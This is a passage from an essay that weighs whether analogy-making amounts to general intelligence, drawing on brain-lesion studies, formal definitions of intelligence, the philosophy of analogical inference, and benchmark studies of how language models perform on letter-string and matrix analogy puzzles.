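Brain damage can impair one ability while sparing another, so studies of patients can test Hofstadter and Sander's claim that everyday recognition and distant analogy share a mechanism.

Waltz and colleagues (1999), in *A System for Relational Reasoning in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, studied patients with a degenerative disease that damages mainly the frontal lobes in some people and mainly the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, in others. According to *Relational Integration in the Human Brain* (Holyoak and Monti, 2020), the patients solved problems like Raven's and ordered people by height from statements about pairs of them. Some problems required no relations, some required one, and some required combining two. The frontal patients did well on problems that required no relations or one, but fell to chance on those that required two. The temporal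 patients did almost as well as healthy people on all the problems. But the frontal patients did better than the temporal patients on tests of knowledge, such as naming objects.

The frontal patients could name things but not combine relations, and the other group had the opposite pattern, which is evidence against a single mechanism. It isn't conclusive, since a person may recognize a duck and still be unable to find the word. The frontal patients had also lost something broader than analogy, because putting people in order of height, which is deduction, became impossible for them at the same point as the matrix problems.

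Analogies that depend on knowledge are hard for both frontal and temporal patients. Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues (2004), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning*, asked patients questions such as "Play is to game as give is to what?", with a choice of "party" or "take". "Party" is correct, because people play games and give parties, but "take" is more closely associated with "give". Frontal patients had particular trouble when the wrong answer had the stronger association, while temporal patients did worse than healthy people on every type of question. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the frontal patients could not suppress the wrong answer and that the temporal patients had lost some of the knowledge they needed. In a computer model, they reproduced the frontal pattern by weakening inhibition and the learning of correspondences, and the temporal pattern by deleting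 links to meanings. Solving even a short analogy therefore depends on memory and self-control as well as mapping.

The largest study of analogy after brain damage is *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), which included 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain, mostly from strokes or tumors. In its analogy test, participants saw a set of colored numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. For example, if one number in the original set differed from the rest in color, the right choice might have one number that differed in size. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent.

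| Group | Analogy | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 79% | 83% |
| Damage toward the back of the brain | 77% | 79% |
| Left frontal damage | 73% | 76% |
| Right frontal damage | 63% | 68% |

All the groups scored above 96 percent when they only had to choose the set that looked most similar, so the frontal patients had no general problem with seeing or comparing the numbers. They also did as well as the others on naming and understanding grammar. But their difficulties went beyond analogy, and the right frontal areas that mattered for the analogy test overlapped with those that mattered for deduction and Raven's. An earlier study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested 227 patients on Raven's and likewise found impairment only after frontal damage, especially on the right.

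Researchers still disagree about where in the brain relational reasoning takes place. Holyoak and Monti assign it mainly to the left side, drawing partly on brain scans of healthy people. Scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Mole and colleagues have better evidence of that dependence, at least for their own tests. The disagreement matters little to the claim that analogy is central to human intelligence, since both accounts tie analogy closely to deduction.

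The frontal lobes also support many abilities other than analogy. One group of frontal patients, described in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, had a deficit of 0.46 standard deviations in fluid intelligence and 1.30 in listing words quickly. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review of research on the very front of the brain, reports that patients with damage there often struggle with real-life problems. These patients do poorly on analogies but also have trouble remembering to carry out their plans, so their difficulties in daily life can't be evidence about analogy alone.

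### Language, causal models and learning from others

Other researchers put language at the center of human thought. The best argument for this view is that language lets people combine ideas without limit and pass them on, so that someone can learn a mushroom is poisonous without eating it. Marc Hauser and colleagues think that recursion, the ability to build phrases inside phrases, is the unique part of human language, and that most of the rest of human thought differs from animal thought only in degree.

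Language helps with analogy. Kotovsky and Gentner's four-year-olds, for example, did better once they had learned words for patterns. In *Why We're So Smart*, Gentner argues that human intelligence comes from analogy and language together. Comparing examples helps children learn words for relations, and the words then help them make new comparisons. This account fits the evidence better than one based on either ability alone. Mole and colleagues' frontal patients did poorly on analogies although their naming and grammar were normal, so those language skills are not enough for analogy. Analogy also does not obviously explain recursion, because putting one phrase inside another combines phrases rather than comparing them.

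A causal model represents what would happen if someone changed something. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but a person with a causal model knows that moving the needle by hand won't cause one. Such knowledge lets people make tools, treat diseases and plan for situations they have never met. Analogy is a good source of causal models. Holyoak gives the example of a Roman engineer who proposed that sound consists of waves because it rebounds from barriers as water does. But the engineer first had to know something about water waves, and checking an analogy also takes causal knowledge. People who suggested spreading the doctor's rays out over time had to work out what the rays would do to healthy tissue.

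The case for social learning starts from the claim that a person could invent very little alone. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagine a child who grows up alone on a desert island. They think the child's adult mental skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". Gick and Holyoak's results fit this view in one respect, because the solution rate rose from 8 to 76 percent when someone else supplied both the source analogy and the advice to use it.

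Culture may affect how well people handle relations. Fox (2013) found that people born around 1990 could match objects in Raven's problems at more abstract levels than people born around 1940. Fifty years is too short for much genetic change, so schooling or some other part of the environment is a more likely cause. But social learning also requires a mind that can use what others offer, since a dog may spend its whole life with a human family and never learn what a promise is.

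Penn and colleagues respond to all three rival explanations by arguing that human language, culture and causal reasoning each depend partly on the ability to represent relations between relations. They also argue that neither language nor culture alone could have produced the gap between people and other animals. If they are right, relational thought is still central to human intelligence. But analogy is then one result of that ability, alongside grammar and deduction, and premise 1 is true only if "analogy-making" means relational thought in general.

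## Whether one ability can amount to general intelligence

Suppose premise 1 is true and analogy-making is the core of human thought. According to premise 2, this core is enough for general intelligence. To test premise 2, imagine a pure analogy-maker, a machine with this ability and no others. When people show it two situations, it finds a good description of each, maps one onto the other, draws the inferences that the mapping suggests, and forms an abstraction of what the two have in common. It does this perfectly, but it knows only what people show it. This is a generous version of the ability because it includes finding the right descriptions, which SME does not do.

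Whether such a machine would be generally intelligent depends on what general intelligence is. Researchers have defined it by the rewards a system can earn, by how efficiently it learns, and by how it compares with people on a range of tests. In everyday use, the phrase loosely means being able to deal with the problems people deal with.

### Earning rewards in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them, such as a game. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins the coins if it is right. One head is always the best guess if the coins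 are fair, but an agent that keeps count may discover that they are biased and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's performance in every environment into a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment.

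The weighting applies Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Letter puzzles and Raven's Progressive Matrices also require a preference for simple rules, so the pure analogy-maker should have this preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, but different weights would not help the pure analogy-maker much, because its problem is with V.

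The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards in only one environment. Rewards also depend on what an agent does. The pure analogy-maker could see that a new game is like an old one, but it would still have to choose a move. If it moved at random, it would have the lowest score of any agent that isn't trying to fail.

Adding a rule to do whatever earned the most in the most similar past situation would not fully solve the problem, because such a rule fails in some very simple games that Legg and Hutter describe. In one, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. After climbing, it slides down on the next turn and earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom, however well it recognizes the situation. To do better,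 it has to look at least two steps ahead.

Legg and Hutter also describe AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, and it never maps one situation onto another. So by their definition, analogy-making is not sufficient for intelligence, and in principle it isn't necessary either.

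### Learning efficiently

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes this as a ratio, which comes to roughly this:

intelligence = range of new situations the system can handle ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is whatever the system has before it starts to learn, and experience is its practice or training data. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because an engineer can otherwise raise a machine's skill by supplying more data or more built-in rules.

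The pure analogy-maker does best on this definition. Chollet holds that all thought combines two kinds of analogy. Value-centric analogy compares things by overall similarity, as when someone sorts the beetles in a garden into types. It underlies perception and intuition, and needs a lot of experience to become reliable. Program-centric analogy looks for exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces them with one. Chollet thinks it underlies reasoning and planning and can work from as few as two examples. A machine perfect at both would need very little experience.

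Even so, Chollet's own plan for building an intelligent machine combines analogy with program synthesis, in which a computer generates possible programs and tests them against examples until it finds one that fits. Analogy can make this search much shorter, just as an experienced programmer thinks of only a handful of approaches, but the machine still needs another process to put the pieces together and test the result. Chollet also treats acquiring abstractions and recombining them as separate parts of intelligence.

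If analogy-making includes recombination and testing, a perfect analogy-maker probably satisfies Chollet's definition, but one could reject that definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems right, because an elderly doctor who now learns slowly but still diagnoses difficult cases is intelligent.

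### Matching people across ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores correlate. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10 percent of the total score.

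A system with perfect on-the-spot reasoning and nothing else would therefore score 10 percent. The pure analogy-maker would probably score less, because this ability has several parts:

| Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Weight | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4% | Finding the rule in puzzles like Raven's |
| Deduction | 2% | Working out what must follow from a set of statements |
| Theory of mind | 2% | Judging what another person knows |
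| Planning | 1% | Fitting a trip around flights and appointments |
| Adaptation | 1% | Finding a sorting rule from feedback, then dropping it when it changes |

Only induction clearly tests analogy, so the machine scores about 4 percent. Even that assumes it can see and read, since half of the induction score comes from picture puzzles and half from word puzzles. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, 27 percent overall, with a score of 0 for on-the-spot reasoning.

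These figures follow from the weights, so they are not independent evidence against premise 2. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they did not know which matter most in a machine. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to do well on other tests too, but this need not be true of computers. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed about thirty programs that take intelligence tests, starting with Evans's, and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test.

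Someone who accepts premise 2 could also object that the score measures only what a system can do now, and that a perfect analogy-maker might later learn history and mathematics. This is a good objection, since such learning could supply several of the missing abilities. But a machine can't learn history unless it can store long-term memories, which is a separate ability that being good at analogies doesn't provide.

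Other researchers think adding up the scores is too lenient. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. Its speed earns it 9 points toward general intelligence, although it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being adequate in every area, so that an extreme weakness in one impairs the whole. One way to reflect this in the overall score is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero then makes the overall score zero, so the pure analogy-maker, which has several zeros, would score zero.

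### Solving the problems that people solve

In the everyday sense, a generally intelligent machine can do more or less what intelligent people do. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a slightly more precise definition, in which the machine must cover the full range of problems that people solve, though it may solve them differently. This includes working out what the problem is. To protect Venice from flooding, for example, people have to decide whether to raise the city, put barriers across the entrance to the lagoon, or reduce the carbon in the atmosphere.

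Analogy is often useful for seeing a problem in a new way. One of Roitblat's examples is a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover it. A person can't try every arrangement, since even the complete board can be covered in over 12 million ways. But opposite corners are the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and only 30 of the other, and each domino has to cover one square of each color. The pure analogy-maker might see that this is like a dance where 32 men and 30 women try to form couples, which makes it obvious that the dominoes can't cover the board.

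But people spend most of their week on other things, such as noticing that the milk has run out, remembering a promise, and deciding which of two jobs can wait. The pure analogy-maker would do nothing until someone showed it two situations to compare. So it is not generally intelligent in the everyday sense, unless the abilities it lacks are forms of analogy or merely resources that anyone could supply.

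### Knowledge, memory and what is relevant

Suppose a greenhouse owner puts the pure analogy-maker in charge of some wilting tomato plants. It knows nothing about plants, so it has nothing to compare them with. This gap may not count much against its intelligence. Knowledge is a resource for intelligence, and a brilliant person who had never seen a tomato plant wouldn't know what to do either. People also learn much of what they know about one plant by analogy with others.

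But someone who knows nothing can't start by making analogies, because they have nothing to draw them from. People start with a few basic expectations about the world, and Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles assuming that everyone who takes them has these expectations. So the pure analogy-maker needs either some initial knowledge or a way to learn by observation.

The machine also needs to remember that it watered the tomatoes yesterday and that they are no better. It could keep this record in a notebook, and many AI systems use something similar. Hendrycks and colleagues say engineers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long texts to work from or letting it search stored documents. They consider these workarounds inefficient and think they fail on tasks that take days or weeks of accumulated experience. A better notebook might solve that problem, but the machine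 would still have to decide what to write down and which page to read.

This is an example of a difficulty that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that any belief may bear on any other. A fact from botany could matter in astronomy, and nobody can list in advance all the facts relevant to a question. A machine with a million memories could compare a new situation with each of them, but if the answer depends on two memories together, it has about 500 billion pairs to consider. A quick first search like MAC/FAC's avoids most of this work but may miss sources that look different on the surface.

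Fodor regarded analogy as the purest example of the problem, since it connects subjects that had seemed unrelated. A defender of premise 2 can therefore say that finding relevant memories is part of analogy-making, and that a perfect analogy-maker would be perfect at this too. This is a fair reply when the relevant memory is the source of an analogy, because retrieving a source is the first stage of making one. But a memory can be relevant without being similar to the situation at hand. If a neighbor sprayed weedkiller yesterday, this may explain why the tomatoes are wilting, but a machine that searched its memory only for things similar to wilting tomatoes would miss it.

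### Telling good analogies from bad

Suppose the machine now remembers that another grower's tomatoes wilted last summer and recovered after watering, and it must decide whether to water these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of this argument. The source (the other grower's plants) and the target (these plants) are alike in some known ways, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. That conclusion can be false, so the reasoner needs a way to tell when to trust it.

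The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions in 1966:

- The source and target must share some observable properties.
- In the source, the shared properties must be causally connected to the further feature.
- The target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source.

The greenhouse analogy meets the first condition, because both sets of plants are wilting. It may meet the second, since last summer's plants wilted for lack of water and recovered when watered. But if the greenhouse soil is soaking wet, the analogy fails the third, because plants with waterlogged roots also wilt and more water would make them worse. To apply Hesse's conditions, the machine has to check the soil, and it needs the knowledge that the soil matters.

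Hesse's conditions are helpful but too strict. For a given perimeter, the rectangle with the largest area is a square, which suggests that for a given surface area, the box with the largest volume is a cube. This is a good analogy even though it involves no causes. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and the noise it makes. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out. He didn't know of any cause that connected the twelve properties with this one.

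According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for judging analogies. Counting similarities and differences does not work, because many of them are irrelevant. Matching structure is not enough either. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same color as" follows the same logic among swans as "has the same length as" does among line segments. If one swan matches a second in color, and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and the same is true of the lengths of line segments. Swans of the same color are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that line segments of the same length are too.

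*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* likewise concludes that an inference needs further premises besides the shared properties. The philosopher John Norton thinks these come from facts about the particular subject, so no universal pattern of argument can replace them. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that philosophers should stop looking for a universal pattern. Bartha's own theory, from an earlier book, has two more modest requirements. The source must have a clear connection between the known likenesses and the further feature, and there must be no strong reason to think the same connection could not hold in the target. The swan example fails the first requirement because the logic of color-matching has nothing to do with why swans flock, but a reasoner needs to know about swans to recognize this.

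#### Atoms as tuning forks

Bad analogies can be hard even for experts to detect. A glowing gas gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, called its spectral lines. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms produced these lines the way a tuning fork produces sound, so they looked for the patterns that musical vibrations make. A vibrating string, for example, sounds at a lowest frequency and at whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics.

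In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney found that three of hydrogen's four most visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. They could therefore be the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration. The match was extremely close, but on the same scale the remaining line comes at about 30.24, which isn't a harmonic at all. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that fits all four, in which the frequencies are proportional to

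1/4 − 1/n², for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Multiplying by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32, so three of the lines matched a musical pattern by coincidence. The explanation came later, with quantum mechanics. An atom gives off light when it drops from one energy level to another, at a frequency that depends on the difference between the two.

The pure analogy-maker might well have accepted the musical analogy, since it had a familiar source, a consistent mapping and precise numerical support. A better analogy-maker might have rejected it by comparing it with earlier theories that had fitted some of the data by luck. People do learn from such precedents, so judging an analogy partly involves making others. But the comparison with earlier theories is also an analogy, and it could be misleading too. Someone still has to measure the remaining line, see that it doesn't fit, and treat this as a reason to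 give up the idea.

### Causes, plans and goals

A similar limit applies to causal knowledge, which an analogy can transfer only if the source already contains it. If nobody knows whether the tomatoes are wilting from too much water or too little, the gardener can water half of them and leave the rest. An analogy with an earlier experiment may suggest this test and even its design, but the gardener has to observe the plants to learn the result.

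Planning can also draw on the past, since most plans are adapted from old ones. Chollet goes further, saying that structural analogy underlies planning in general. One of the planning tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues use shows what remains to be worked out even with an old plan to start from. A traveler must spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and the other two cities.

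The three cities can be visited in six orders. Because of the flights, London has to be in the middle, which leaves two orders. Bucharest has to come last because of the friend, so only one order remains. The stays add up to 16 days but the trip lasts 14, so each of the two flight days has to count for both cities. The traveler is in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, in London on days 7 to 10 and in Bucharest on days 10 to 14. Remembering other trips might lead the planner to look at the flights first, but the planner still has to check the plan against every requirement to show that it works.

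Most of the definitions do not require a machine to have its own goals. Legg and Hutter supply the goal through rewards, and Chollet's puzzles come with a task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues omits autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether a system may wait for instructions. This supports a defender who says that goals are not part of intelligence. For example, an architect can be brilliant while designing only what clients ask for.

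The defender is probably right that a machine could take its goals from people, but it still has to act on them. Similarities between this year's tomatoes and last year's don't determine whether to save them or pull them up and plant beans. Once the owner has decided to save them, the machine has to work out what to do first, notice when this isn't working, and stop when the job is done. Each step may involve an analogy, but the machine also needs a way to keep comparing the state of the tomatoes with what the owner wants and to choose actions that reduce the difference.

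### Intelligence without new memories

Some of the abilities that the pure analogy-maker lacks matter more than others, and general intelligence does not require all of them. The best-known example of a person who lacked a major ability but could still reason is Henry Molaison. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. For the rest of his life he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and reason about what was in front of him. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported that after the operation he had scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, on which the average is 100.

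Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain anything new can be called generally intelligent. Most people would say that Molaison was. A person like him who was excellent at everything else could score 90 percent on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use. They discuss a machine with this profile and say that "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. That seems true of Molaison too, since he needed other people to look after him. But a geometric mean would give him a score of zero, the same as a stone. Such a mean may help predict whether someone can live independently, but it is a poor definition of intelligence.

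Some people with frontal damage plan badly, and others can't see, hear or read, yet none of them stops being intelligent for that reason alone. This doesn't show that the pure analogy-maker could be intelligent without all of these abilities, as a defender of premise 2 might go on to suggest. A group of abilities can be necessary even if no single one is, just as an orchestra can play without any one of its musicians but not without most of them.

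Molaison's case also differs from the pure analogy-maker's because he had 27 years to learn a language, find out how the world works and acquire the habits of ordinary life, and he kept most of this after the operation. His case shows that a mind can stay intelligent after it loses the ability to store new memories, but not that it could have become intelligent without ever having that ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more like Molaison, since they had learned from enormous amounts of text before Hendrycks and colleagues tested them, and both scored zero for storing new memories. The pure analogy-maker has no earlier learning to draw on, and it cannot acquire any unless someone gives it a memory.

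## Letter-string analogies in language models

According to premise 3, a computer could abstract and make analogies. Earlier evidence for this came mostly from programs built to make analogies, such as Copycat, which solved letter puzzles. Language models can solve the same puzzles, although nobody designed them to. They learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a model that solves a letter puzzle is making an analogy or repeating something like what it has read.

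### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) began the dispute by comparing GPT-3 with undergraduates in Los Angeles. Its letter puzzles used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter, or sorting letters into order. Harder puzzles had a less obvious target. For example, if abcd changes to abce, then ixjxkxlx should change to ixjxkxmx, but the solver has to ignore the x's to see this. Some puzzles applied a letter change to words, so if abc changes to abd, then "cold, cool, warm" should change to "cold, cool, hot". GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students and tended to fail on the same types of puzzle as they did.

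GPT-3 also beat the average of 40 students on number grids modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, although the best student solved every grid. Webb and colleagues had invented the grids for this study, so GPT-3 could not have read the answers beforehand. Students did clearly better than GPT-3 at choosing which of two stories was analogous to a third. When the analogous stories had different characters and settings, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing.

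Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the problem of the doctor and the tumor. It suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumor, but after reading about the general who divides his army, it suggested converging rays instead. When the researchers mixed the general's story with two irrelevant ones, GPT-3 suggested the injection again until they told it to consider the stories, much like the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments. In the children's problem about moving balls to a distant bowl, it could identify which parts corresponded to the genie's jewels and bottles, but its plans made no physical sense.

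They concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that it had acquired the ability without direct training.

### Reordering the alphabet

The standard alphabet appears very often in the text that language models learn from, so a model might solve letter puzzles without a general grasp of "next". Changing the rules is one way to test this. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum of 27 and 62 is 100. Someone who understands addition can work this out instead of giving the memorized answer, 89. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) called familiar problems with altered rules "counterfactual tasks". GPT-4 and other models did better than chance on most of them, but worse than on the ordinary versions.

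Hodel and West soon found that GPT-3 did poorly on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell tested this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or used a made-up alphabet of symbols, and included only the easiest kind of target. For example, if b and u trade places and aucd changes to auce, then ijkl should still change to ijkm.

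Across all the alphabets, 134 people recruited online solved 75 percent of the puzzles. GPT-3 solved 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about equally well no matter how many letters had moved, but the models did worse with reordered letters and worse still with symbols. The models mostly interpreted the instructions correctly. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet, it answered correctly at least 93 percent of the time in every condition.

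People and the GPT models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 39 percent of people's wrong answers followed some other valid rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the tests to harder targets and to the number grids. People did much worse on the harder letter puzzles. With one complication, such as a reversed target, they solved 36 percent and GPT-4 solved 27 percent. The gap between people and GPT-4 was wider on the grids. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right cell blank, and Lewis and Mitchell also tried leaving a random cell blank or replacing the digits with symbols.

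| Solver | Original grids | Blank in a random cell | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Both models beat people on the original grids but fell far behind them when the blank was in a different position, although the rules were the same. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell concluded that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". This was reasonable for the models they tested, which were all versions of GPT-4 or its predecessors.

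### Trouble with counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed a different explanation for the failures on letters. They used a scrambled alphabet from Hodel and West:

| Places | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

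If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to?

In this alphabet, q, a, h and v are in places 13 to 16 and m is in place 18, so the rule is to move the last letter two places along. The letters k, w, b and f are in places 4 to 7, so f becomes t, the letter in place 9, and the answer is k w b t. In easier puzzles, the last letter moves only one place.

The rule is simple once the solver knows the letters' places, but finding them means counting through a list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. Webb and colleagues thought this was why GPT-4 solved only 21.7 percent of the scrambled puzzles. When they asked it how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places, it was right 10.8 percent of the time. They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code to look up the places, and it did about as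 well as people. When they told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5 percent.

A preprint with the same title (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) gives more detail on 120 puzzles. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 that used one-place steps and 30 of the 60 that used two-place steps. It failed all 20 puzzles that required correcting an out-of-order letter, but 16 of those answers followed another valid rule. It also failed nine of the ten puzzles that extended a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it.

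These results are good evidence that counting was the main obstacle in the scrambled alphabet, but they don't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. GPT-4 could usually name the next letter in their alphabets, which is all that some of their puzzles require. Solving a number grid with the blank moved doesn't require counting through an alphabet either, and GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when they checked.

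A skeptic could also say that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues agree, but point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones, and that GPT-4 came up with the conversion itself.

Their defense of premise 3 creates a difficulty for premise 2. They argue that counting and analogy are separate processes, so a model can make analogies even if it fails at counting. But if the two processes are separate, a machine that could only make analogies could not solve even some puzzles about four letters.

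### Five newer models

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on scrambled-alphabet puzzles of this kind. Each model attempted 600 puzzles with one-place steps and 600 with two-place steps.

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.50% | 85.33% |
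| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5 percent on the puzzles with two-place steps. Four of the five models did better, and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes. The human figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from 97 people who took a short online test, and a careful person with a pencil would probably do much better.

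GPT-5.4 got these scores with its reasoning effort set to high. On the low setting, it solved 89.33 percent of the puzzles with one-place steps. Long and colleagues don't mention using a code tool in their own tests, so the best models can apparently now keep track of the places by reasoning in words. This fits the explanation that trouble with counting held GPT-4 back, though newer models have also improved in many other ways.

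Some of the averages combine very uneven results. With two-place steps, Qwen3.8-27B solved 63 percent of the puzzles overall but only 3 percent of those in which it had to correct a letter. GLM-5.3 solved 7 percent of these and Kimi-K3 solved 48 percent. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each puzzle, so some answers marked wrong may have followed another valid rule, as GPT-4's did.

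Scrambled-alphabet puzzles had been online for about three years by then, so the models' training data may have included some. That can't fully explain the high scores, since GLM-5.3 could presumably have been trained on them too.

### Relations as directions between words

Test scores don't reveal how a model finds its answers. In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson suggested that people represent concepts as points in a mental space and relations as steps between the points. To complete "A is to B as C is to D", a person takes the step from A to B and applies it to C:

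D = B − A + C

The four points form a parallelogram, so this is called the parallelogram model. Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3) and "king" at (5, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2), and the same step from "king" leads to (5, 3), where "queen" should be.

Programs can try to solve analogies between real words by giving each word a few hundred coordinates, based on which other words it tends to appear with. This works well for some famous examples, but the result is often closest to one of the three words already in the question, so the program has to rule those out.

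In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that people and six language models gave to 846 analogy questions. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models suggested "shock", which human raters preferred to the best human answer, "chaos". On average, raters scored most models' answers slightly higher than people's, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because people gave more weak answers. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

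When Liu and colleagues used ordinary word coordinates, the answers that raters preferred came closer to completing a parallelogram. Parallelograms in the models' internal representations predicted the ratings much less well. The parallelogram model therefore seems to describe good answers better than it describes how a language model finds them. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) treats geometry as more important. In its task, a model could identify which items played the same role in two domains once its representations of the relations in each domain had lined up.

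### How a model represents and applies a relation

In 2025 a team that included Webb traced the mechanism more directly, identifying three groups of attention heads that work in sequence. Attention heads are small components of a language model that move information from one part of the text to another. Suppose a model is given several groups of three arbitrary words in which the third word always repeats the first, and then has to complete a new group. The first group of heads represents each word by its role in the pattern, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the word that fills it. This is a simple form of abstraction, because the pattern stays the same whatever the words are.

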